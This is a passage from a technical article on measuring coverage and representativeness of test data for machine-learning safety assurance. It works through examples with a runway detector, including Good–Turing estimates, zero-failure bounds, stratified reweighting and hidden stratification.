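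Each image thus has six pairs of values. They called an image covered if all six pairs also occurred in the training data.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from training images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
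| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the classifier did worse on uncovered images. Coverage can therefore help testers pick out difficult images in a large collection.

But at 90 degrees, the classifier also misclassified 79% of the covered images, in which every pair of values had occurred in training. The share of value pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images rose steadily as accuracy fell.

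Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out one factor, the region on the map, because the loop and the brightness hardly change when a digit turns.

They presented their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. In Li and colleagues' early experiments, the number of misclassified natural inputs did not correlate with coverage inside the network. Their results show that a coverage measure can correlate with error, but their measure uses four descriptive factors, whereas Li and colleagues were mainly criticising measures based on neurons.

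### Searching for the largest gaps

A coverage score doesn't show where the gaps are, and a full list of missing combinations may be too long to read. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) shortens the list by looking for the most general gaps. A *pattern* fixes the values of some parameters and leaves the others open. It is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of samples match it. An uncovered pattern is a *maximal uncovered pattern* if opening any one of its fixed parameters would make it covered.

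Say the threshold for the runway detector is 30 images. The test data contain 400 images at dusk and 600 of wet runways, but only 12 that show both. "Dusk, wet runway" is then a maximal uncovered pattern. "Dusk, wet runway, narrow runway" is uncovered too, but it doesn't need its own entry because it is part of the larger gap.

Ten parameters with five values each give 6^10, or about 60 million, patterns, because a pattern can also leave a parameter open. The paper proves that no algorithm can be guaranteed to list all the maximal uncovered patterns in polynomial time, because their number can grow exponentially. Engineers may therefore have to limit the search to patterns with two or three fixed values. These are also the widest gaps, which according to the paper are more harmful than narrow ones in many situations.

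### Situations and scenarios

Tests of road vehicles often use *situation coverage*, the share of possible situations, inside and outside the vehicle, that the tests include. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) explains the purpose of this measure with a car that has to overtake an unusually wide vehicle. If the developers never thought of this case, neither the code nor the requirements address it, so tests that cover all the code and all the requirements will miss the problem. A list of situations that includes the width of other vehicles can reveal it.

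The paper also points out that very little empirical work had evaluated the measure. To show its value, researchers would have to show that tests chosen for situation coverage find more kinds of faults than random tests for the same computing effort. In the ten-parameter example, 1,000 random tests already cover nearly all pairs, so choosing tests systematically saves the most when each test takes a lot of time or money. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that 12 used requirements coverage, 8 used scenario coverage and only 6 used situation coverage.

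Test engineers often take scenarios, such as a car changing lanes in front of the vehicle, from recorded drives and sort them into a catalogue. This can go wrong in two places, since the recordings may lack something that exists on the road, and the catalogue may lack something that exists in the recordings. De Gelder and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed measures of scenario coverage, which Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, describe as two types:

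- Type I: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover.
- Type II: how much of the recorded driving the catalogue covers.

Suppose 1,000 recorded approaches for the runway detector include ten in which a vehicle crosses the runway, and the catalogue has no category for this. Type II coverage is then 99%, and the team can raise it to 100% by adding a category. This would not change Type I coverage. If none of the approaches took place in snow, for example, snow would still be missing from the data.

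De Gelder and colleagues collected more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from HighD, a driving dataset, and showed that 100% coverage is possible under certain conditions. They did not measure how complete the dataset itself is, which they left to future work.

Braat and colleagues adapted the Type I measure to estimate whether a car's route planner has been trained on enough examples. They processed 251,624 scenes from Boston and Singapore and searched each for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. If a combination of patterns occurs c times in the training data and n occurrences count as enough, its coverage is min(n, c)/n. They multiply the coverage by one minus the scene's complexity to get a score, so a more complex scene needs more examples. With n = 1,000, a combination that occurs 250 times has a coverage of 0.25, and a complexity of 0.4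 lowers the score to 0.15.

They report that this score correlates with the performance of a trained planner. But the score mixes coverage with complexity, and a planner would probably do worse in complex scenes anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence for coverage by itself.

### Measuring distances instead of filling bins

Geometric measures treat each test as a point in the parameter space and calculate how much of the space the points occupy, without dividing it into bins.

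The simplest measure divides the volume of the test points' convex hull by the volume of the ODD. With two parameters scaled from 0 to 1, four tests at the corners of the square reach 100%, and a thousand more in the middle would not change the result. Computing the hull also takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) refines the measure by using *alpha-shapes*, which can follow dents in the data. A setting controls how closely they do so, from the bare points at one extreme to the convex hull at the other.

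Another measure is the total volume of spheres drawn around the tests. Circles of radius 0.1 around 100 tests in the square have a total area of 3.14, or 314% of the square, because the sum counts overlapping areas more than once. Halving the radius lowers the total to 79%. With ten parameters, halving the radius would divide the total by 1,024.

*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) measures the joint volume of ellipsoids around recorded scenarios, which avoids counting overlaps twice. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (2022) uses the data to determine the radius of a sphere around each reference sample, extending it to one of the sample's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one sample from the other data set, so it can't exceed 100%. If the reference samples are training images, though, this measure can't reveal conditions that are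 missing from the training data.

*Kernel density estimation* estimates how dense the data are at any point by adding up bell-shaped functions, which Christensen and colleagues' method also uses. In 2024, Hirschle and colleagues proposed using it after finding these faults in hulls and spheres. According to Stefani and colleagues, it scales better and helps to find thinly covered regions. Engineers still have to choose the width of the bells and what density is enough.

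One number is rarely enough to judge coverage with any of these methods. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) therefore reports three: the share of the domain inside the hull, the size of the largest gap, and how unevenly the points are spread. The hull of the four corner tests would cover the whole domain, but the tests would leave a large gap inside it.

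### What full coverage leaves open

Even 100% coverage depends on how the engineers chose the bins. If they distinguished only two equally common values for each of the ten parameters, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and 10,000 random tests would probably include every one. With five values per parameter, 10,000 tests would cover about 0.1% of the combinations.

Tests can also miss a dangerous region when bins are coarse. Suppose the detector fails when the sun is within 3 degrees of straight ahead, and the ODD divides the sun's direction into five bins of 72 degrees. A random image from the bin containing this region has a 1 in 12 chance of showing the failure. Bins of 6 degrees would isolate the region, but they would increase the number of pairs from 1,125 to 3,600 and the number of full combinations to about 117 million.

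Stefani and colleagues propose using finer bins where a parameter matters more for safety, but engineers must then know where that is. Their own example uses equal bins for simplicity.

Another weakness is that a single image fills a cell. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety and compare it with a model of how software tests find faults. In that model, a test has to run the faulty code, the fault has to corrupt the program's state, and the corruption has to reach the output. Filling a cell corresponds only to running the faulty code.

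The one image tested for a pair may also be easy for the detector. If the detector fails on 10% of the images with that pair, a single random image has a 10% chance of revealing a failure, and it takes 29 random images to raise that chance to 95%. Testing the runway detector on 29 images of every pair would take at least 725 tests instead of 25.

A test set that covers all pairs of values can still miss many larger combinations. In the ten-parameter example, 100 tests can contain every pair, but any four parameters have 625 combinations, so the tests include at most 16% of them. A failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet surface, a narrow runway and a nearby motorway may go unnoticed.

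No coverage measure can reveal a parameter that nobody listed. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) likewise notes that methods that group scenarios by their features represent the possible scenarios well only if the features are complete. The runway detector's ten parameters don't include raindrops on the lens, so its tests could reach 100% coverage even if the lens were clean in every image.

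The count is still useful despite these limits, because an empty cell definitely shows that the tests missed a condition, and someone can investigate why. A full cell shows only that the tests included the condition. Coverage also doesn't measure how often the component will fail in service, which is why Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial test selection.

### How likely is a situation that the data lack?

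Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed without a list of everything it could contain. It is called the *Good–Turing estimate*, and *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives it in its simplest form:

probability that the next observation is new ≈ f_1 / n.

Here n is the number of observations and f_1 is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once.

Suppose an airline picks 200 of its landings at random and describes each by light, weather, runway surface and surroundings. It finds 38 different situations, of which 12 occurred once and 7 occurred twice. Dividing the 12 by the 200 landings gives an estimate that about 6% of future landings will involve a situation that is not among the 38.

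This works because each landing can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 199. Its situation is missing from them only if that landing was the sole example, which is true for 12 of the 200 landings, or 6%.

The same method estimates the total probability of the situations seen exactly once as 2 × 7/200, or 7%. So about 13% of future landings will involve a situation with fewer than two examples in the data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses this kind of total, with a threshold that the engineer chooses, to describe how much of a system's operation lacks enough data.

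The estimate is uncertain in small samples. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), every method has a worst-case average squared error of at least about 1/(4n) for n samples. This is a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points for 200 landings and 0.5 points for 10,000.

The estimate also assumes that the observations are independent random samples from the operation of interest. Three common practices break this assumption:

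- *Collecting for coverage.* If a team adds images until every situation has at least two, f_1 is zero and so is the estimate, although the flights themselves are as varied as before.
- *Counting frames.* If each landing supplies 300 frames with the same description, no situation occurs only once, and the estimate is again zero. The team has to count landings.
- *Sampling part of the year.* An estimate from summer landings applies only to summer landings.

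A team can therefore use one random sample of operations for this estimate and a separate, deliberately chosen set for testing.

The result also depends on how finely the team divides situations. In body-sensor data on physical activities, Pal and colleagues counted 14 situations when they divided the data by activity alone, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. Merging situations can only make the data look better supported, so a coarse description understates the gap.

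With a still finer division, they report that about 95% of the probability lies in situations with fewer than five examples. They calculated this figure using the observed frequencies as probabilities instead of the Good–Turing formula, so every unseen situation has a probability of zero. In one of the data sets, neighbouring five-second recordings overlap by half, so they are not independent.

For continuous quantities such as glide path angle, no two landings are exactly alike, so every one would count as new. In *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, Maurer (2022) instead considers the probability that the next observation lies further than a distance r from every sample. An extension of the Good–Turing estimate can estimate this probability, but he found no error bound that holds for every distribution. The engineer also has to choose r and a way to measure distance.

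Even a good estimate of how often unseen situations occur doesn't measure how dangerous they are. If 0.1% of landings involve an unseen situation, the detector may handle all of them or fail in every one.

### Filling the gaps with generated images

Once engineers know which combinations are missing, they can try to record them. If that is too slow or dangerous, they can simulate them, edit existing images or use a generative model. Ashmore and colleagues suggest splitting O into inputs developers can collect and inputs they can only generate. One method they list is the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which learns the distribution of existing images and produces new ones like them.

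Each method has different limitations. A GAN trained on daytime images has no examples of dusk to learn from. An editing program can draw rain over a dry scene, but a real wet runway also reflects the sky and the runway lights. A simulator can produce any combination of its settings, but it may draw every runway with the same clean edges, which the detector could learn to rely on.

Ashmore and colleagues expect evidence that generated data represent the real world. The simulator also needs verification and validation, since simulation bugs have affected machine learning systems. They list two open challenges: showing that synthetic data suit the real operational domain rather than the quirks of a simulation (DM02), and verifying the accuracy of a complex simulation (DM11).

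Simulated images that look realistic to people are weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a model may respond to details that people overlook. A more direct check is to reproduce real landings in the simulator and compare the detector's results on each pair of images. Suppose the detector fails on 15 of 300 real images and on 15 of their simulated counterparts, but only two landings appear in both groups of failures. The failure rates are the same, yet the simulator does not reproduce what makes the real images difficult.

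This check requires real images, but engineers most need simulation for conditions where none exist. A simulator that matches real images of landings in rain and at dusk may still render snow inaccurately. The evidence for snow then depends on the physics of the simulation and on a few real images, if the team can obtain any.

Developers should therefore count real and generated images separately. An assessor who learns that 850 pairs appear in camera images and 250 only in simulated ones will judge the tests differently from one who is told only that they cover 1,100 of 1,124 pairs, which sounds almost complete.

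## Should test data mirror operation or give rare conditions more weight?

A test set that contains every required combination of conditions can still have too few images of some combinations. Suppose 2% of the landings in the runway detector's intended use take place at night, and the team can collect 10,000 test images, each from a different landing. If the images mirror operation, 200 show night landings. To learn as much about night landings as about day landings, the team needs 5,000 images of each.

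A representative test set lets engineers estimate how often a detector will fail in service, while a set balanced between day and night lets them estimate how well it works in each condition. With a fixed number of tests, the two aims conflict because every extra night image replaces a day image.

Practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) used "representative" to mean covering the situations in which a system must behave safely, rather than in this statistical sense. By that definition, the set with 5,000 night images is more representative. An interviewee who works on vehicle fleet data also gave a reason not to copy recorded frequencies. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so they never appear in the data.

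### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the detector passes all 200 night tests. If its true failure rate at night is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200. For p = 1.5% the chance is about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. With 5,000 night tests and no failures, the bound falls to 0.06%. The *rule of three* gives nearly the same bounds by dividing 3 by the number of tests.

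The same reasoning gives the number of tests needed. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the formula

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

where c is the confidence and p the failure rate to rule out. At 95% confidence, ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 tests without a failure, 0.5% takes 598 and 0.2% takes 1,497.

Their application estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because it assumes that every test is equally likely to fail, and a 17-year-old is harder to recognise as under 18 than a 12-year-old. Night landings also differ in difficulty. If the team picks them at random, the bound still holds, but only for night landings on average. The team can infer little from it about rainy nights, because the 200 images may include only a few.

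Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also choose the software's decision threshold after the test, setting it so that the software classifies every under-age face correctly. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. A team that lowered the runway detector's confidence threshold until the detector found the runway in all 5,000 night images would have the same problem, and would need new images to establish a bound.

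A perfect test score does not prove that there is no risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand against drawing that conclusion, and notes that the usual bell-curve approximation can fail when events are rare or absent. With no failures, the approximation gives a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

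A test can also allow some failures, provided the team sets the limit beforehand. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, a component must miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it does. In 100,000 test images, a miss rate of exactly 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average. A component with a higher rate could still miss fewer than 200 by chance, so the test must show fewer than 149.

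### Correcting for an uneven test set

Now suppose the detector really fails on 0.1% of day landings and 2% of night landings. In the evenly split set, the team can expect 5 failures by day and 100 at night, or 1.05% of the 10,000 tests. As an estimate of failures in service, this is more than seven times too high. To correct it, the team weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of operation:

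0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.138%.

Statisticians call this *stratified* estimation. The team divides the landings into groups, tests a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its true share of landings. This lets the team freely choose how many tests to run in each group. The table compares three ways to divide 10,000 tests. The typical errors are standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the assumed failure rates, and the last column shows the 95% bound if no night test fails.

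| Night tests | Day tests | Typical error, overall rate | Typical error, night rate | Bound on night rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,800 | 0.037 | 0.99 | 1.5% |
| 830 | 9,170 | 0.034 | 0.49 | 0.36% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.20 | 0.06% |

The even split makes the estimate for night about five times more precise and the overall estimate only slightly less so. Even the overall estimate is most precise with about 830 night tests, more than a set that mirrors operation would contain, because results vary more in a group that fails more often. The team can't know this number in advance but could estimate it roughly from a small first round of tests.

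Separate rates are also useful when operation changes. If a cargo airline makes 60% of its landings at night, the same test results give a predicted failure rate of 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.24%. The overall rate from a purely representative test would apply only to the original mix of flights, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs.

Reweighting corrects only for the groups the team has defined. If all 5,000 night images come from two brightly lit airports, the measured night failure rate may be wrong even though the 2% weight is correct.

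### Looking for failures on purpose

If test images are chosen to mirror operation and the model is very accurate, people spend most of their labelling effort on images it got right. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) therefore considers this approach inefficient. DeepEST, a method from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), picks more of the inputs that the model is likely to get wrong and corrects for this when estimating accuracy. If low-confidence images are ten times as likely to enter the test as others, each failure among them should count one tenth as much.

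The gain depends on having a good guide to likely failures. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) examines the simplest guide, which groups images by the model's own confidence. This worked much worse when the model was poorly suited to the operational data, since a model in unfamiliar conditions may be confidently wrong. Operational tests are meant to detect this mismatch between model and data.

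### Where the target frequencies come from

Both the reweighting and any claim that data are representative depend on knowing how often each condition occurs in operation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a procedure for setting these *target distributions*. For each parameter in the ODD, engineers use the first of the following that is available:

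1. representative data from real operation;
2. data from a representative reference simulation;
3. a statistical assumption with a physical reason behind it;
4. expert knowledge or an existing standard.

If none is available, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They always record where the target came from so that an assessor can challenge it.

The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, applied this to two experimental collision-avoidance systems, the vertical system from their study of combinations and one that advises on turns. They had 1.97 million rows of recorded simulation states for each system. They had no suitable operational data, so they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, they assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's vertical speed, because aircraft rarely climb or descend at extreme rates. They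 assumed a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, because a simulation that records at fixed intervals captures each remaining second about equally often.

### Measuring the distance from the target

Stefani and colleagues divided most parameters into 100 bins and compared the share of data in each bin with the target share. They first considered the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts:

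χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

If the sum, χ², exceeds a limit, the test rejects the claim that the data follow the target. But for the same proportions, the sum grows with the amount of data. Suppose the target puts half the encounters in each of two bins and the data contain 50.2% and 49.8%. With 1,000 encounters, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million, it is about 31.5, so the test rejects the data even though the difference from the target is negligible in practice.

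The test also rejected the time to closest approach in the vertical system's real recordings at every number of bins, although its distribution was almost perfectly uniform. The test assumes independent observations, but many rows in these data are successive moments of the same encounter. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used this test in 2023 on the durations of flight phases and also reported that it may reject data that visually match the target.

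The researchers therefore used two measures of how large the difference is, rather than a test of whether one exists. *Cramér's V* removes the effect of the number of samples n:

V = √(χ² / n).

In the example with two bins, V is 0.004 for both amounts of data. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the target share P with the observed share Q in each bin:

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q).

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. D rises most when bins that should contain data have hardly any. An empty bin would make D infinite, so the researchers replaced each empty bin's share with 10^−6 and rescaled the rest. They rated a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate, below 0.50 as poor and anything higher as a fail. The corresponding limits for V are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. These bands are engineering guidance, as EASA sets no numerical limits.

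| System and parameter | Target | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
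| Horizontal: bearing of intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: intruder's speed (20 bins) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Data can fill most of a parameter's bins without matching the target distribution. For relative altitude, the data reached almost 90% of the bins, but most of the recorded states lay within 500 ft of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target spread them over 2,800 ft in each direction. The method therefore requires at least one sample in every bin for each parameter, and both measures must then be within their limits. Four of the eight parameters met both requirements.

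### How much the ratings can support

The altitude result depends partly on the assumed target. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the recordings may be closer to real traffic than the target is. The same recordings might pass against a target derived from surveillance data. The ratings therefore illustrate the method without establishing whether these data represent real aviation.

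The value substituted for the observed share of empty bins also affects the divergence. An empty bin with a target share of 1% adds about 0.09 if its observed share is set to 10^−6, and about 0.16 if it is set to 10^−9. This choice alone can change a rating from "good" to "moderate". The researchers fix one value for all parameters and document it, which makes results comparable, but the choice is still arbitrary.

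The two measures gave different ratings for three of the eight parameters, all of them with empty bins. The published values of V look too small for the printed formula, which may explain part of this disagreement. By that formula, a V of 0.17 means that at most 8.4% of the data would have to move to another bin to match the target, which doesn't fit the description of the altitude data. According to the paper's discussion, V is also divided by the degrees of freedom, which would be 99 for 100 bins. If the values in the table were calculated this way, the printed formula would give values about ten times as high. All three disputed parameters would then fail on both measures, and the distance to the intruder would drop from excellent to moderate.

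A more basic problem is that both measures can rate a test set as good when it barely covers a rare condition. Suppose only one of the runway detector's 10,000 test images shows a night landing, although the target is 2%. Both bins contain a sample, the divergence is 0.09 and V is 0.14, so the set counts as "good" on both measures. The evenly split set has a divergence of 0.60 and a V of 3.4, and fails. Both ratings correctly describe the overall mix, but a team that relied on them would accept a set that provides almost no evidence about night landings and reject the one that provides the most.

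The procedure also makes it awkward to add rare cases. It checks representativeness before combinations. Adding images for a missing combination changes the frequencies, so the representativeness check must be repeated. Reweighting would help. If each night image in the evenly split set counts as 0.04 images and each day image as 1.96, the weighted shares are 2% night and 98% day.

### Several conditions at once

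The measures above cover one parameter at a time. If 2% of landings are at night and 10% are in rain, and the two are independent, 10,000 representative images should include 20 of rainy nights. A set of the same size with 200 images of dry nights and 1,000 of rainy days would match both targets but include no images of rainy nights.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares whole combinations of conditions instead. Its simplified example for a road vehicle has two values each for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, which makes 32 combinations. One of its measures is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each combination's share of the data and its share of operation. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals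 the largest difference between the data and operation in the probability of any group of combinations. The evenly split runway set has a distance of 0.48.

Operators rarely know the true shares, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a range for the distance. They combine the observed operation with a set of plausible prior beliefs, each weighted as a certain number of imaginary observations. Suppose the airline has examined 100 landings and found 3 at night. Its experts previously thought the share was between 1% and 20%, and the team gives this belief the weight of 10 landings. The estimated share is then between (3 + 0.1) / 110 = 2.8% and (3 + 2) / 110 = 4.5%. A test set with 2% night images is therefore 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points away from operation. With 10,000 observed landings, the prior belief would hardly matter, so a wide range is a sign that the team needs more operational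 data.

Even this method wouldn't detect the missing rainy nights. They make up 0.2% of landings, and leaving them out while keeping the individual totals right produces a distance of only 0.004. A low distance shows that the common combinations have the right proportions, but the team still has to count its images of the rare ones.

### Three kinds of imbalance

Ashmore and colleagues describe three ways in which a data set can be unbalanced. In *class imbalance*, some correct answers are much more common than others, as in the earlier set of 1,000 images of which 950 show a runway. In *feature imbalance*, some values of an input property are more common than others. Their example is a model meant for people of all ages whose data comes mostly from people between 20 and 40, which can easily happen when volunteers supply the data.

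Counting samples reveals imbalances in the data, but their effects on a model are harder to predict. Ashmore and colleagues list two open challenges, understanding how feature imbalance affects a model (DM08) and correcting for it (DM09). A detector trained on few night images may do badly at night, or it may do well because runway lights make the task easier.

*Within-class imbalance* is harder to find. A class may contain small isolated groups, which Ashmore and colleagues call *small disjuncts*. For example, six of the 950 runway images might show grass airstrips, which look more like fields than paved runways. Counting the images in each class would not expose this group, because the runway class as a whole is large. Searching for regions of the data with only one class can help, as can consulting people who know the operation, but finding small disjuncts is also an open challenge (DM07).

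Developers often handle class imbalance in training by *oversampling*, which adds examples of the rare class, or *undersampling*, which removes examples of the common one. They can also give rare examples more weight in the training error, but Ashmore and colleagues warn that this can be ineffective for deep networks that make many passes over the data.

Neither kind of resampling suits test data well, because only new images of the rare class add evidence. The team could copy each of the 50 images without a runway 19 times to get 950, but if the detector gives no false box on the originals, it will give none on the copies. The 95% bound on its false-box rate is still 5.8%, though someone who counted the copies as separate tests would calculate 0.3%. If the team instead discards 900 runway images, the classes are equal, but the bound on missed runways rises from 0.3% to 5.8%.

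It is usually better to keep all the test images, report each group separately and reweight the results when an overall figure is needed. Reweighting is only arithmetic on finished results, so unlike weighting in training, it doesn't depend on how a network learns. For the runway detector, the report would give the rate of missed runways among images with a runway and the rate of false boxes among images without one, separately for day and night.

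### Groups hidden by a good average

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) provides strong evidence for separate reporting. The study examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of scoring a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

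A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the patients whose pneumothorax it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, so the average mostly reflected performance on treated patients, although it is untreated pneumothorax that threatens a patient's life.

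These test data may well have mirrored the hospital's archive, but a tool that helps doctors find new cases will be needed mainly for patients who don't yet have a drain. A test set can therefore represent the wrong population, and comparing it with the archive's frequencies wouldn't reveal the problem.

In a second example, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the 90.0% figure is imprecise (95% interval roughly 75% to 97%), but the difference was still statistically significant. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) notes that such gaps between groups can exceed 20% and recommends that every group be large enough to give a meaningful result on its own.

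Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups:

- *Schema completion*: experts list the important groups in advance and label the test data with them. This gives clear results, but experts can't list a group they haven't thought of.
- *Error auditing*: a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how the radiologist found the chest drains, but people may overlook a group with only a few images.
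- *Algorithmic measurement*: software groups images that the model represents similarly, and people examine groups with many errors.

The third method worked on the chest X-rays. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in a group with many errors, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. The method did not usefully separate a set of bone X-rays. The groups can also change between runs, so *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages the results over several random starting points.

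A team that searches through many groups will also find some that look bad only by chance. If a detector fails on 2% of all images and the team divides 5,000 images at random into 100 groups of 50, about two groups will show a failure rate of 8% or more. The team should therefore collect new images of any suspicious group before drawing conclusions.

### Weighting by harm

In the chest drain example, the rarer patients were also the ones in greater danger. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) argues that medical models generally neglect rare but critical cases because training rewards average performance. It proposes reporting the performance gap for rare cases and giving clinically important cases more weight, with the weights chosen through structured deliberation.

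For the runway detector, suppose a failure at night does ten times as much harm on average as one by day, because the crew can't see the runway well enough to notice the error. If a daytime failure counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per 100 landings is 0.98 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.098 by day and 0.02 × 2 × 10 = 0.4 at night. Night landings make up 2% of operation but account for 29% of failures and 80% of the expected harm.

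The result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which someone has to justify. Night landings account for 67% of the harm with a factor of five, and 89% with a factor of twenty. A weighted total also lets an improvement in one condition offset a decline in another. If a new version of the detector failed on 0.01% of day landings and 2.4% of night landings, its total harm would be slightly lower than before, even though night landings had become more dangerous.

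*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses severity to set a limit on missed detections, without weighting the test images. Its example component looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and helps warn the crew. The safety assessment rates the loss or malfunction of the warning as minor because the pilots also watch for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. The paper divides this allowance among the parts of the system and derives a limit of 2 × 10^−4, or one missed sign in 5,000.

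The component examines 12 images of each sign and reports the sign if it detects it in at least six. It therefore misses a sign when it fails on seven or more images. If each image fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit at p = 0.124. The paper sets the requirement slightly lower, at 10% missed images. To check it, the measured rate has to be close enough to the true one, and the paper uses

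η ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the permitted difference, which the paper sets at 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ, the chance of a larger difference, is 0.001. These values give a sample size of 26,393, drawn independently from a representative distribution.

Missing one image in ten is acceptable for this safety function only because the component combines 12 images and the calculation treats their failures as independent. The paper acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent, and says that engineers can't use the same assumption to verify the finished component. Suppose the detector misses every image of one sign in ten, perhaps the dirty ones, and no image of the others. It meets the 10% requirement per image but misses 10% of the signs, which is 500 times the limit. Engineers therefore have to test whole approaches to a sign as well as single images,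 and count missed signs rather than missed frames.

The limit in this method is also an average over all operations. A runway detector with an actual failure rate of 0.138% would meet an overall limit of 0.2%, despite failing on 2% of night landings. If the safety assessment shows that failures at night are more severe, night landings can have their own stricter limit, so that better daytime performance can't offset those failures. For a limit of 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 night tests without a failure. Getting that many from a test set that mirrors operation would require about 1.5 million landings.

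## How are inputs caused by faults elsewhere in the system found and tested?

Engineers use the system's design to work out which faults could change the model's input, such as a cracked lens or a failed data cable. They produce most of the affected images artificially because they can't schedule these faults the way they can schedule a night flight.

### Following the image from lens to model

In the invented runway detector, light passes through a lens to an image sensor, which turns it into numbers. A processor in the camera corrects these numbers, and a data link carries them to the aircraft's computer. There, receiving software stores the image and pre-processing software passes it to the model. A failure in any of these six parts can change the model's input.

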